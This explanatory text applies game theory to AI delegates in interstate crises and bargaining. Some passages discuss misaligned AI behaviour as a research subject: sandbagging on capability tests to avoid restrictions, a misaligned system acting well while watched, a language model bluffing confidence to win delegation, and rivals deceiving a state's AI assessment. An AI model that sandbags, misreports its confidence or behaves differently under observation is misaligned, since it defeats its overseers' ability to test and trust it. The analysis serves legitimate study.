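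Another of his examples also involves the problem of two delegates. Each can stand its state's forces down or keep them on guard. Standing down together is worth 4 to each state, standing down alone is worth 0, and staying on guard is worth 3 whatever the other side does. In one equilibrium both stand down, and in another both stay on guard. A rule against standing down seems harmless to a state that expects the other to stay on guard. But if even one state adopts the rule, the better equilibrium disappears, because the other state's delegate then does better by staying on guard too.

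## What is hidden about a state and about its AI

The types in the border dispute were simple. The defender was firm or soft, and the challenger's report was alarming or reassuring. Real governments hide much more, so a modeller has to choose a type space, the set of all types each player might have. A hidden feature belongs in it if learning that feature would change what somebody does.

### Choosing the type space

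Models of war usually include up to three hidden features of a state: its strength, its resolve and the losses it would suffer in a war. In the border dispute we could merge all three, because the challenger only cares whether the defender will fight. In other games they have to stay separate. A strong defender is more likely to fight and also does more damage when it does, so a challenger that discovers the defender's strength must revise both its prediction of whether the defender will fight and its own expected payoff from war. If it discovers only that the defender is resolute, it revises the prediction but not the damage it expects.

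A state with an AI delegate has at least four more features that a rival may not know:

- the delegate's objective;
- its competence, meaning what it is able to do and how well it reads the evidence;
- its authority, meaning what it may do without asking anyone;
- its instructions, meaning what the leaders have told it to aim for.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, similarly define an AI system's type as the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the information it will receive. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, uses nearly the same list, but lets the type change over time and separates what a system can do from what it has permission to do. This distinction matters in a crisis because a delegate that can blind a rival's radar but lacks permission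 needs only an order to become dangerous, whereas one with permission but no ability would first need an upgrade. Instructions should also be listed separately from the objective, because leaders can rewrite instructions overnight, while the objective comes from training and is much harder to change.

The joint type of a state and its delegate can then be written as

θ = (strength, resolve, cost of war; objective, competence, authority, instructions).

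A type also includes beliefs, such as those that follow from an alarming or reassuring report. Even if every feature has only two possible values, the number of cases grows quickly:

| What the type includes | Types per state | Pairs of types for two states |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, resolve, cost of war | 8 | 64 |
| The same, plus four features of the delegate | 128 | 16,384 |
| The same, plus an alarming or reassuring report | 256 | 65,536 |

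With three values per feature, the last row would have about 43 million pairs, and a common prior has to give each pair a probability. With two values per feature, sixteen numbers would determine all 65,536 probabilities if the features were independent, but the features probably aren't. For example, a government that expects to lose its forces in the first hour of a war has a reason to give its delegate more authority, so weakness and authority may go together.

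It is better to shrink the type space by merging types that behave identically. Suppose the challenger thinks the defender's leaders are firm with probability 0.3, and moves because its expected payoff from doing so is 1. Now add a 0.2 probability, whatever the leaders are like, that the defender's delegate is authorised to open fire by itself and would do so. The probability of a fight rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, the expected payoff from moving falls to −0.4, and the challenger stays out. It doesn't need to know whether the leaders or the delegate would start the fighting, so the model needs only two types of defender, one that would fight and one that would not. If the defender's leaders could order a withdrawal after the first shots, the modeller would have to separate the cases again, because soft leaders would give the order and firm ones would not.

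### When a state does not know its own type

In Harsanyi's games, each player knows its own type. This assumption is reasonable for a government's resolve and usually for the size of its army. It is much less reasonable for the objective of an AI system that the government bought from a company, because neither of them fully understands the system.

The standard fix is to make the delegate a separate player. Its objective and competence are then part of its own type, and the leaders' type contains only the leaders' beliefs about both. No player knows all of θ. The mathematics still works, but the model must assume that the delegate knows its own objective, or at least acts as if it did.

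Davis's assumption that a rival knows more about a state than the state's own leader does becomes less far-fetched when the state delegates to an AI, because a rival that stole a copy of the AI, or bought the same commercial model, might have tested it more thoroughly than the state had.

### How far a player foresees its own choices

Political scientists faced a version of this problem before AI. A leader who issues a threat may not know how much he will want to carry it out months later, and somebody else may be in office by then. Bas, Signorino and Whang built the Correlated Agent Model in *Knowing One's Future Preferences* (2013) to measure how much this uncertainty matters.

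In the crisis game, State A either leaves the status quo alone or challenges State B. If challenged, B concedes or resists. If B resists, A either stands firm, which means fighting, or backs down. Each payoff has a part that everyone can see and a private part. The model splits A into two agents, A1, which decides whether to challenge, and A2, which decides whether to stand firm. They share the visible part of A's payoffs, but each has its own private part. The correlation between the two private parts is ρ.

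At ρ = 1, A1 knows exactly what A2 will want, which is what traditional signalling models assume. At ρ = 0, A1 knows no more about A2's wishes than B does, and B learns nothing about A2 from the challenge. Let D be the visible advantage of standing firm over backing down, and let ε be the private advantage that A1 sees. The private parts follow normal distributions, and A1's estimate of the probability that A2 will stand firm is

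Φ((D + ρε) / √(2 − 2ρ²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If D = 0 and ε = 1, the estimate is 0.50 when ρ = 0, 0.66 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.93 when ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, it approaches certainty.

Bas and colleagues fitted the model to 93 crises between 1919 and 1931 and 2,094 cases without a challenge. Letting ρ differ from 1 improved the fit (p = 0.03), and the model correctly predicted the final choice between fighting and backing down in 76–79% of cases, against 59% for the traditional version. When they let ρ depend on the challenger's population, the estimate was 0.26 for a challenger of average size and 0.99 for the largest. The probability that B would resist fell by 11% from the smallest challenger to the largest, since B could infer more from a challenge by a large state.

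These estimates are shaky. Only 49 of the crises reached A's final choice, and the effect of population just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Population is also an odd measure of self-knowledge, justified partly on the grounds that the median opinion in a large country is less likely to shift at random. The result that the traditional assumption is too strong seems better supported than any particular value of ρ.

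The model can be extended to AI, though Bas and colleagues do not do so. A1 would be the leaders, who decide whether to issue a challenge, and A2 would be the AI delegate, which decides whether the forces hold their position when the rival resists. ρ would then measure how well the leaders' preferences predict the delegate's choice.

In a simplified version with two types, leaders are resolute or irresolute with equal probability, and the delegate's preference matches theirs with probability (1 + ρ)/2. If all resolute leaders issue a challenge and a third of irresolute ones bluff, a rival that sees a challenge concludes that the leaders are resolute with probability 0.75 and that the delegate will stand firm with probability 0.5 + 0.25ρ. If the rival loses 6 by conceding and 10 in a war, it concedes only when the delegate's probability of standing firm is above 0.6, which requires ρ to be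 above 0.4. Below that, the rival resists even though it has correctly inferred that the leaders are probably resolute. A state that can't predict its delegate therefore has trouble making credible threats, and it also risks the delegate doing something the state regrets.

The example holds the leaders' behaviour fixed, but in a full equilibrium they would bluff more or less often as ρ changed. It also assumes that the rival knows ρ. Finally, ρ covers only unpredictability, so a delegate that is always somewhat more aggressive than its leaders can have ρ close to 1. The modeller should represent that aggression by giving the delegate different visible payoffs.

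### Delegating without knowing whether the AI is aligned

The Correlated Agent Model needs a probability distribution for the delegate's preferences, but a government may have no basis for one. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who knows only that an AI is either aligned and maximises the designer's payoff, or misaligned and minimises it. The designer weighs the best case, in which the AI is aligned and its data turn out to be as useful as they could be, against the worst case, in which the AI is misaligned and the data are as useful as possible for doing harm.

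The medical treatment example also applies to a naval patrol. Suppose 900 ships pass through a strait and 400 of them carry banned weapons. Boarding a smuggler is worth 1, boarding an innocent ship is worth −1, and leaving a ship alone is worth 0. The navy can't check the AI's reasoning about individual ships, but it can set the number of boardings and limit the data the AI sees.

With unlimited data and a quota of 400 boardings, an aligned AI might board all 400 smugglers, for a payoff of 400, while a misaligned one might board 400 innocent ships, for −400. A navy that puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case would value using the AI at −100, so it would do better to board nobody. Changing the quota does not help. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unlimited data, any improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by at least as much.

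Limiting the data does help. Suppose the navy restricts the AI to data that could prove a ship guilty but could never push its probability of guilt below one third, and cuts the quota to 150. In the best case, all 150 ships the AI picks are smugglers, and the payoff is 150. In the worst case, the AI picks the ships that look most innocent, but a third of them are still smugglers, so the payoff is 50 − 100 = −50. The weighted score is 3/8 × 150 − 5/8 × 50 = 25, which is the best this navy can do. The navy should therefore withhold evidence that would clear innocent ships, since a misaligned system would use it to find them. When most ships are guilty, the navy should instead limit evidence of guilt.

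Fudenberg and Liang also show that the AI's discretion is most valuable relative to its risk where the navy's own information leaves it nearly undecided. With these payoffs, boarding is worthwhile if a ship is more likely than not to be guilty. Suppose shipping falls into groups with guilt rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. As the navy grows more worried about the worst case, it should take decisions about the 1/10 group away from the AI first, then the 7/10 group, and the 4/9 group last.

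A quota works for patrols, inspections and other decisions that a state makes hundreds of times, because someone can count actions such as boardings. It gives little protection when the decision is whether to fire one missile. The model also leaves out rivals who react to the policy and AI systems that are partly aligned. It assumes an AI that tries to do as much harm as possible, which is an extreme description of a training error but a fair one of an AI that an enemy has secretly taken over.

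For less extreme cases, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) finds that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the person delegating or can do more. Delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

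A government would want to test its AI system before relying on it. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the fact that a test can prove that a system has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A system that breaks a cipher in a test must have at least that ability, but one that fails may be either unable to break it or deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models sandbagged after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

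Suppose a system is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and that a system with the ability hides it 40% of the time. If the system passes a test for the ability, it certainly has it. If it fails, the probability that it has the ability is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If capable systems always hid the ability, the probability after a failure would stay at 50%, so the test would provide no information.

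Whether a delegate gains by hiding depends on how its owner uses its test score. In the main example, the right action is an alert level between 0 and 1, and every level is equally likely to be right. The delegate sees the right level but prefers one that is higher by its bias b, and it can't go above its capability c. The owner tests the delegate and then caps the alert level. A low cap makes the delegate overreact less often but stops it from responding properly to grave threats. If the owner knew b and c, the best cap would be 1 − b, or c if that is lower.

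Suppose a weak system has c = 0.7 and a strong one has c = 1. If the weak system has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, the ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.9. The strong system gets more freedom by showing its ability, and the weak one can't imitate it, so the owner does as well as if it knew everything. If the biases are swapped, the ideal caps are 0.7 for the weak system and 0.6 for the strong one. The strong system then does better by failing the test on purpose, so the owner's best option is a single cap for both, which is 0.7 if the two systems are equally likely. Bergemann and colleagues prove the general result for a continuous range of capabilities. Testing gives the owner the best possible outcome if more capable systems are less biased, but is no better than a single cap if they are more biased.

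A state therefore needs to know how an AI's ability and bias are related before it can tell whether testing is useful, and it can't learn this from the tests themselves. It also has to guard against a double deception, in which a system hides an ability during testing to get looser limits and then uses that ability in the field. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) adds that if the owner can't commit in advance to how it will use the results, testing helps only when the AI has imperfect recall, so that it can't work out from memory whether it is being tested.

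The same asymmetry applies to a rival's system. A successful demonstration in front of foreign observers proves a minimum level of ability, but little can be concluded from the absence of one, so estimates that count only what rivals have demonstrated will tend to be too low. The delegate may also hide an ability from its own government, which then gives the rival an honest but mistaken assurance that the system lacks it. All of this assumes a sound test, because a system that has seen the answers beforehand can fake competence, and so can a government that stages a demonstration.

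The asymmetry covers abilities only. A misaligned system can pass for an aligned one simply by behaving well while somebody is watching.

Bergemann and colleagues model several AI systems at once. Each system's type includes its beliefs about the others' abilities, preferences and beliefs, with no common prior assumed. This would suit rival states, but the proposed solutions rely on a designer who sets every system's rewards. A government can do this for its own systems, but no one can do it for the systems of two enemy states.

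### Asking the AI how confident it is

Leaders can also ask the system whether it can handle a task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses what happens when the answer affects whether the system gets used. The user in the paper could be a ministry choosing between an AI system and its own analysts.

The game has two rounds, with a new task in each. The user can do the task herself, which always works and gives her a payoff of 0.5. If she delegates, she pays the AI a fee of 0.1 whether or not it succeeds, and receives 1 if it does, so she should delegate only if the chance of success is above 0.6. The AI succeeds at easy tasks with probability 0.85 and at hard ones with probability 0.15. It knows whether the task is easy or hard, and tells the user that its confidence is high or low.

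The user doesn't know whether the AI is honest or how able it is. An honest AI always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees over the two rounds. An able AI finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one only 20%. One report can move the user's beliefs about honesty and ability in opposite directions. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the AI is honest and a 50% probability that it is able, and expects every strategic system to claim high confidence. A report of low confidence then proves that the system is honest, but lowers the probability that it is able from 50% to 20%. Unless she delegates, she also doesn't find out whether the AI would have succeeded, so a ministry that never uses its system gets no evidence from its performance.

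With those starting beliefs, a high report comes from an easy task two thirds of the time. The chance of success is 0.62, so she delegates, but only by a small margin. If she thought only 30% of systems were honest, the chance of success would be 0.56 and she would do the work herself, even though the AI might be excellent.

Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which strategic systems report truthfully and their reports matter. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. The system would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff. They also find equilibria in which a strategic system sometimes hides that a task is easy, but only when the user thinks most systems are dishonest.

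They then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, play the AI. They told it the true probability of success, so that any false report would be a choice rather than a mistake, and varied the user's beliefs and the importance of the first round. Over about 4,000 trials, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed 72% of the time in settings where the theory predicts it should always bluff. It may have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated the effect on the user. On average, it forecast a 68% chance that she would delegate after it reported high confidence, when in fact she was certain to.

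The model had to judge its own chances of answering real multiple-choice mathematics problems correctly. Outside the game, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

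Arghal and colleagues calculate that the bluffing they measured in the first experiment would deprive a trusting user of 68% of the gain from an honest system. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffs could recover less than a third of that loss. The rest is unrecoverable because the model describes easy and hard tasks in the same words, so even a sceptical user can't tell them apart. If every system were strategic, a trusting user would be better off without AI if fewer than 64% of systems were able.

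The experiment used one model, which was prompted to act as a strategic agent and maximise its payoff. It therefore shows what such a model does when given this incentive, but is little evidence of how often deployed systems have it. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and with other versions the trusting user's loss rose as high as 85%. Whoever writes a system's hidden instructions can thus change how reliable its confidence reports are, and if a contractor writes them, the ministry reading the reports may never see the instructions.

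## Bargaining in a crisis, and what better AI assessments change

In the border dispute, the defender could only fight or yield. Real governments can also bargain, and this makes war harder to explain. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree on the final settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from doing so. His model also lets us calculate what happens when one side gets an AI system that estimates how willing the other is to fight.

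### Why a deal normally exists

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A win a war with probability p, and let war cost the two sides c_A and c_B. A expects p − c_A from war and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer a deal that gives A a share x whenever

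p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war is costly.

The argument assumes that leaders would rather have half the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. It also assumes that they can divide the prize, which looks doubtful for something like a throne. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, followed a dispute over which prince would rule Spain. Fearon replies that governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. He thinks that when leaders reject such compromises, the reason is usually domestic politics.

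Disagreement about who would win can keep states from seeing the splits that both would prefer to war. If both states in the $100 example were sure of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split would give both that much. But by Harsanyi's argument for a common prior, rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds. If they disagree, they must have different information, and they could avoid a war by sharing it.

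Fearon gives two main reasons why states may fail to reach a deal. One is that a state may be unable to convince the other that it will keep its word. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to extract more. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay from 2025, argues that this problem in particular could lead to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

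The other reason is that states gain by misrepresenting what they know. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

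States may also want to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced this, and detailed proof would have helped them prepare.

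### One demand against an unknown rival

In Fearon's model, A makes one demand and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose each side would win a war with probability 0.5, and war would cost A 0.1 of the territory's value. War would cost B 0.1 if B is tough and 0.3 if B is weak, and only B knows which it is. Because costs are measured relative to the territory's value, B may be tough either because it would lose little in a war or because it values the territory highly.

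| | B is tough | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **B's payoff from war** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Largest demand B accepts** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **A's payoff from war** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If A knew B's type, it would demand 0.6 or 0.8 accordingly and there would be no war. If it doesn't, it has to weigh a safe demand against a risky one. Both types accept 0.6. Only a weak B accepts 0.8, so if t is the probability that B is tough, demanding 0.8 gives A an average of

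0.8(1 − t) + 0.4t = 0.8 − 0.4t.

A's average payoff from demanding 0.8 is above 0.6 when t is below one half. At t = 0.4, A demands 0.8, gets 0.64 on average and goes to war whenever B is tough, so the risk of war is 40%. At t = 0.6, A demands 0.6 and never fights.

B can't solve the problem by announcing its type. If A lowered its demand whenever B claimed to be tough, a weak B would make the same claim and get 0.4 instead of 0.2. Fearon considers announcements that don't directly affect either side's payoff. He proves that in equilibria where A doesn't randomise, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

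The sudden switch at one half comes from having only two types. Suppose instead that B's cost of war could be anything between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. If A raises its demand slightly, it gains a little from every B that still accepts, but a few more Bs fight. Let H(z) be the probability that B's cost is below z, and h(z) the corresponding density. The best demand x balances the gain and the loss when

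h(x − p) / [1 − H(x − p)] = 1 / (x − p + c_A).

Here the solution is x = 0.65, with a war risk of 37.5%. A would avoid all risk only if war cost it at least 0.4. When A's own costs are modest, it normally accepts some risk of war.

### An AI assessment of the rival

Now give A an AI system that classifies B as tough or weak and is right 80% of the time about either type. If B is tough with probability 0.6, the possible combinations have these probabilities:

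| | Report: tough | Report: weak |
|---|---|---|
| **B is tough** | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| **B is weak** | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If the system reports "tough", B is tough with probability 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and A demands 0.6 as before. If it reports "weak", that probability is 0.12/0.44, or 27%, so A demands 0.8, and the two fight if B is actually tough. The system raises the risk of war from 0 to 12%. It also raises A's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.64.

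If B is tough with probability 0.4, the same system lowers the risk of war instead of raising it. A makes the safe demand after a report of "tough", so war occurs only when B is tough but the system reports "weak". The risk of war falls from 40% to 8%, and A's expected payoff rises from 0.64 to 0.68.

Information affects the outcome only when it changes what A does. When B is probably tough, A is already cautious, so only a report of "weak" changes its demand, making it bolder. When B is probably weak, A is already bold, so only a report of "tough" changes its demand, making it more cautious. A gains 0.04 from the system in both cases, so its gain doesn't show whether the system makes war more likely. B's average payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.336 in the first case and rises from 0.28 to 0.304 in the second.

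The risk also depends on how accurate the system is:

| Accuracy | War risk if B is tough with probability 0.6 | War risk if B is tough with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 0 | 40% |
| 70% | 18% | 12% |
| 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 60% or below, A does best to ignore the report. Just above 60%, where the system is barely good enough for a cautious state to act on, the risk in the middle column jumps to its highest level, 24%. It then falls steadily as the system improves.

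The outcome is worse still if A overrates the system. If A trusts a system that is right only 55% of the time, the risk rises to 27% and A's payoff drops to 0.59, below the 0.60 it could get by ignoring the report.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) finds a related effect when the hidden feature is B's strength. Only B knows A's chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A receives one noisy piece of news, which is more likely to be good when A's chance is higher. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Without news, A demands 0.9 and the risk of war is 80%, which is so high because A knows so little. After bad news, A demands only 0.7, yet the risk rises to 84% because B is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even that. After good news, the risk is 67%. Since good and bad news are equally likely, the average risk falls to about 76%.

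In this example, having news makes war less likely overall, but bad news makes it more likely. With longer series of signals, Fey finds cases in which A will almost certainly end up facing a higher risk of war than it would have without signals. Earlier work by Reed suggested that reducing uncertainty lowers the risk of war, but Reed held A's average estimate of its chances fixed, and real evidence usually changes that average too.

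The calculations for the AI system assume that only A has the system and that B doesn't react to it. They also assume that A knows how accurate the system is, and that it has no aims of its own that would lead it to misreport.

### When B can deceive the assessment

Suppose a weak B can spend resources to ensure that A's system classifies it as tough, perhaps by staging exercises or planting messages for the system to intercept. If A makes the smaller demand after a report of "tough", a weak B gains 0.2 from that report. Deception raises the probability of that report from 20% to 100%, so a weak B would spend up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on deception.

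If deception costs more than that, nothing changes. If it is free, A learns no more from the report than from an announcement by B, so A makes the demand it would have made without the system. The risk of war then falls back to 0 when B is probably tough and rises back to 40% when B is probably weak.

At a price in between, both sides randomise. Let deception cost 0.08:

| | B is tough with probability 0.6 | B is tough with probability 0.4 |
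|---|---|---|
| **How often a weak B deceives** | 62.5% | 42% |
| **How often A demands 0.8 after "weak"** | 50% | 100% |
| **How often A demands 0.8 after "tough"** | 0 | 50% |
| **Risk of war** | 6% | 24% |
| **A's expected payoff** | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A's payoffs are the same as they were without the system. This holds whenever deception lowers a weak B's payoff by less than 0.16, because weak Bs then deceive just often enough to make A indifferent between following and ignoring the report that would have changed its demand. A system that is right 80% of the time in peacetime tests can therefore be worth nothing against a rival that knows how it works.

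A tough B has no reason to interfere in this example, since it gets 0.4 whether it accepts the smaller demand or fights over the larger one. But *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) argues that a strong state that expects to fight may want its opponent to underestimate it, because surprise is an advantage in war. Suppose B is tough with probability 0.6 and feigning weakness raises the share of tough Bs that the system misreads as weak from 20% to 40%. A would still be right to demand 0.8 after a report of "weak", and the risk of war would double from 12% to 24%.

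States also create some of the uncertainty their rivals face. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that states building up their forces before a negotiation have reasons to keep each other uncertain about their resulting strength, even though this creates a risk of war. A state that expects its rival's surveillance to improve may respond by concealing more.

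B may even be unsure of its own type. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that receives a demand and can spend resources to learn its own strength in private, as governments do through exercises and weapons tests. In the running example, suppose B is tough with probability 0.6 but doesn't know its type. It expects 0.32 from war, so A demands 0.68 and B accepts.

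Now suppose B can pay for an AI simulation that reveals its true costs. If B expects A to demand 0.68, learning its own type is worth 0.048, because B will fight if it learns that it is tough. If B expects A to demand 0.60, the information is worth nothing, because B will accept the demand whatever it learns. When the simulation costs less than 0.048, there is an equilibrium in which B sometimes buys it and A sometimes demands 0.68 and sometimes 0.60. The risk of war in this equilibrium is 14% at a price of 0.024 and almost 29% at a price just below 0.048. Above 0.048, B never buys the simulation and there is no war.

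With a continuous range of strengths, Gibilisco and colleagues also find that war is most likely when learning is moderately expensive. As this kind of analysis gets cheaper, the risk of war could therefore rise before it falls. In their model, more initial uncertainty can make peace more likely if it is mainly about B's own costs. If B discovers that it is weaker than it thought, it may accept a demand it would otherwise have refused.

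### A loyal AI that leaves its side worse off

In the example with A's assessment, A could always ignore the report, so having the system never hurt A. But Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (October 2026) prove in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that an informed AI can hurt the side it is trying to help, even when it shares that side's objective and makes no mistakes.

In one of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none. The defender's payoff comes first in each pair:

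| | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker launches a major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Attacker launches a minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Attacker stays home** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker can't tell the types apart. Its average payoff would be 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

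An AI that knows the defender's type and can publish proof of it will do so when the defender is strong. The attacker then doesn't attack, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker also treats silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, so the defender's average payoff drops from 2 without the AI to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. The AI can't avoid this by always staying silent, because once it sees that the defender is strong, publishing the proof gives the defender a higher payoff.

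With these payoffs, the AI hurts the defender whenever the probability that the defender is strong is above one quarter, so the result doesn't require the types to be equally likely. Below one quarter, the attacker would have launched a major attack even without the AI, so disclosure can't make the defender worse off.

Keeping the AI's advice private doesn't always help. In another game, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess costs it 10. The attacker chooses between a harsh plan and a mild one:

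| | Harsh plan | Mild plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender declines to guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender guesses wrongly** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too dangerous, so the defender declines, the attacker chooses the mild plan, and the defender gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the truth, the defender's best choice against either plan is to make the correct guess. The attacker anticipates this and switches to the harsh plan, which leaves the defender with 2. The attacker can do this without intercepting the AI's advice, as long as it knows that the defender has such an AI.

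In both games, the defender would be better off if it could commit the AI to silence beforehand and convince the attacker that it had done so. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to prove that the effect is possible, so the games don't show how often it would occur in real crises. Mattsson and colleagues also assume that the AI knows the truth and that everyone trusts what it says.

Sometimes an AI can help by disclosing only part of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues prove this with a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides hear everything the AI says. The game has four equally likely situations. In two of them, one of the defender's evacuation routes is flooded, and the defender wins if it picks the other. In the other two, one of the attacker's air corridors is unguarded, and the attacker wins if it picks that corridor. If the AI says nothing, each side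 wins half the time. If it reveals everything, each side wins in the two situations where the information is useful to it, so each still wins half the time.

The AI does better by revealing which route is flooded and sending the same message in both air-corridor situations. The defender then always wins in the first two situations and wins half the time in the others, or 75% of the time overall. The AI doesn't need to promise silence, because it never has a reason to tell the attacker which corridor is open. Real information rarely divides so neatly into what to reveal and what to withhold, and computing the best public disclosure can be very hard even in restricted security games.

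### What holds for any bargaining procedure

A's single take-it-or-leave-it demand is a strong assumption. In a real crisis, either side might make proposals, call in a mediator or attack after its own offer is rejected, and small changes to these rules can overturn a model's conclusions. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore looked for results that hold under any procedure. They assume only that either side can reject a settlement that is worse than the war it expects.

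Their main tool is the revelation principle. Any equilibrium of a bargaining procedure, however complicated, can be reproduced by a neutral machine that receives each state's confidential report of its type and then plays that type's equilibrium strategy. No type could gain by changing its strategy in the original game, so no type gains by lying to the machine. Every equilibrium outcome can therefore also be reached by a procedure in which all states report honestly, and a proof that no procedure can guarantee peace only has to consider procedures of that kind.

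When states are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, there is always a procedure with a peaceful equilibrium. In the running example, an arbitrator could propose an even split. A would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war, and B would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 or 0.2 it expects, so both would accept.

Such a settlement can't give tough types more on average than weak ones, however. If it did, weak types would claim to be tough, since doing so would carry no risk of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that tougher types can do better than weaker ones only if there is some chance of war. In the one-demand game, for example, when B is tough with probability 0.6, both types get 0.4 and there is no war. When the probability is 0.4, tough Bs get 0.4, weak ones get 0.2 and the risk of war is 40%.

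A perfect AI assessment that B couldn't manipulate would get around this result, because the theorem assumes that A can learn B's type only from how B behaves in the bargaining. A would demand 0.6 from tough Bs and 0.8 from weak ones, and nobody would fight, because a weak B couldn't pass as tough.

Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous, because a state's hidden strength changes what its rival can expect from war as well as what it can expect itself. Suppose each side is strong or weak with equal probability. If they are equally strong, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the stronger one wins 80% of the time. A strong state then expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If war costs it 0.1, it won't accept a settlement worth less than 0.55 on average.

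In a procedure that always ends in peace, weak states would claim to be strong, so they must get as much as strong ones. Each side therefore needs at least 0.55, or 1.10 in total, but the prize is worth only 1, so no mediation or negotiation can guarantee peace.

Under Fey and Ramsay's general condition, some procedure has a peaceful equilibrium if the total cost of war, c₁ + c₂, is at or above a threshold. Otherwise, every procedure carries some risk of war. The threshold is the strongest country 1's average chance of winning minus country 1's average chance of winning against the strongest country 2. In the example it is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If the total cost is below the threshold, an outside power could make peace possible by adding the shortfall to the prize, here 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. When the total cost is low, the necessary subsidy can be nearly as large as the prize.

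Better assessments can lower the threshold. If an AI made A's strength known to both sides while B's stayed hidden, the threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, whether A was strong or weak. A total cost of 0.20 would then be enough to make a peaceful procedure possible.

The historical record gives some grounds to doubt that leaders reason about strength this way. If they did, a rival's refusal to back down should make them less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in the records of any crisis, although leaders often revised their views of a rival's resolve. He suggested that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secret information.

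### Which side has the information

States may not use a peaceful procedure even when one exists. In *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, Leventoğlu (2022) considers a state that can dictate the procedure. It will choose the one that is best for itself, even if that risks war. For example, when B is tough with probability 0.4, an even split would give A 0.5, but demanding 0.8 gives it 0.64 on average. Leventoğlu proves that when the hidden feature is the other side's cost of war, the best procedure for the state in charge is equivalent to Fearon's single demand.

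When the hidden feature is strength, it matters which side knows it. Let A dictate the procedure, let war cost each side 0.1, and let A's chance of winning be either 0.65 or 0.35 with equal probability. Applying Leventoğlu's results to these numbers, and adding the two cases without private information for comparison, gives:

| Who knows A's chance of winning | Risk of war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
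|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Only A | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
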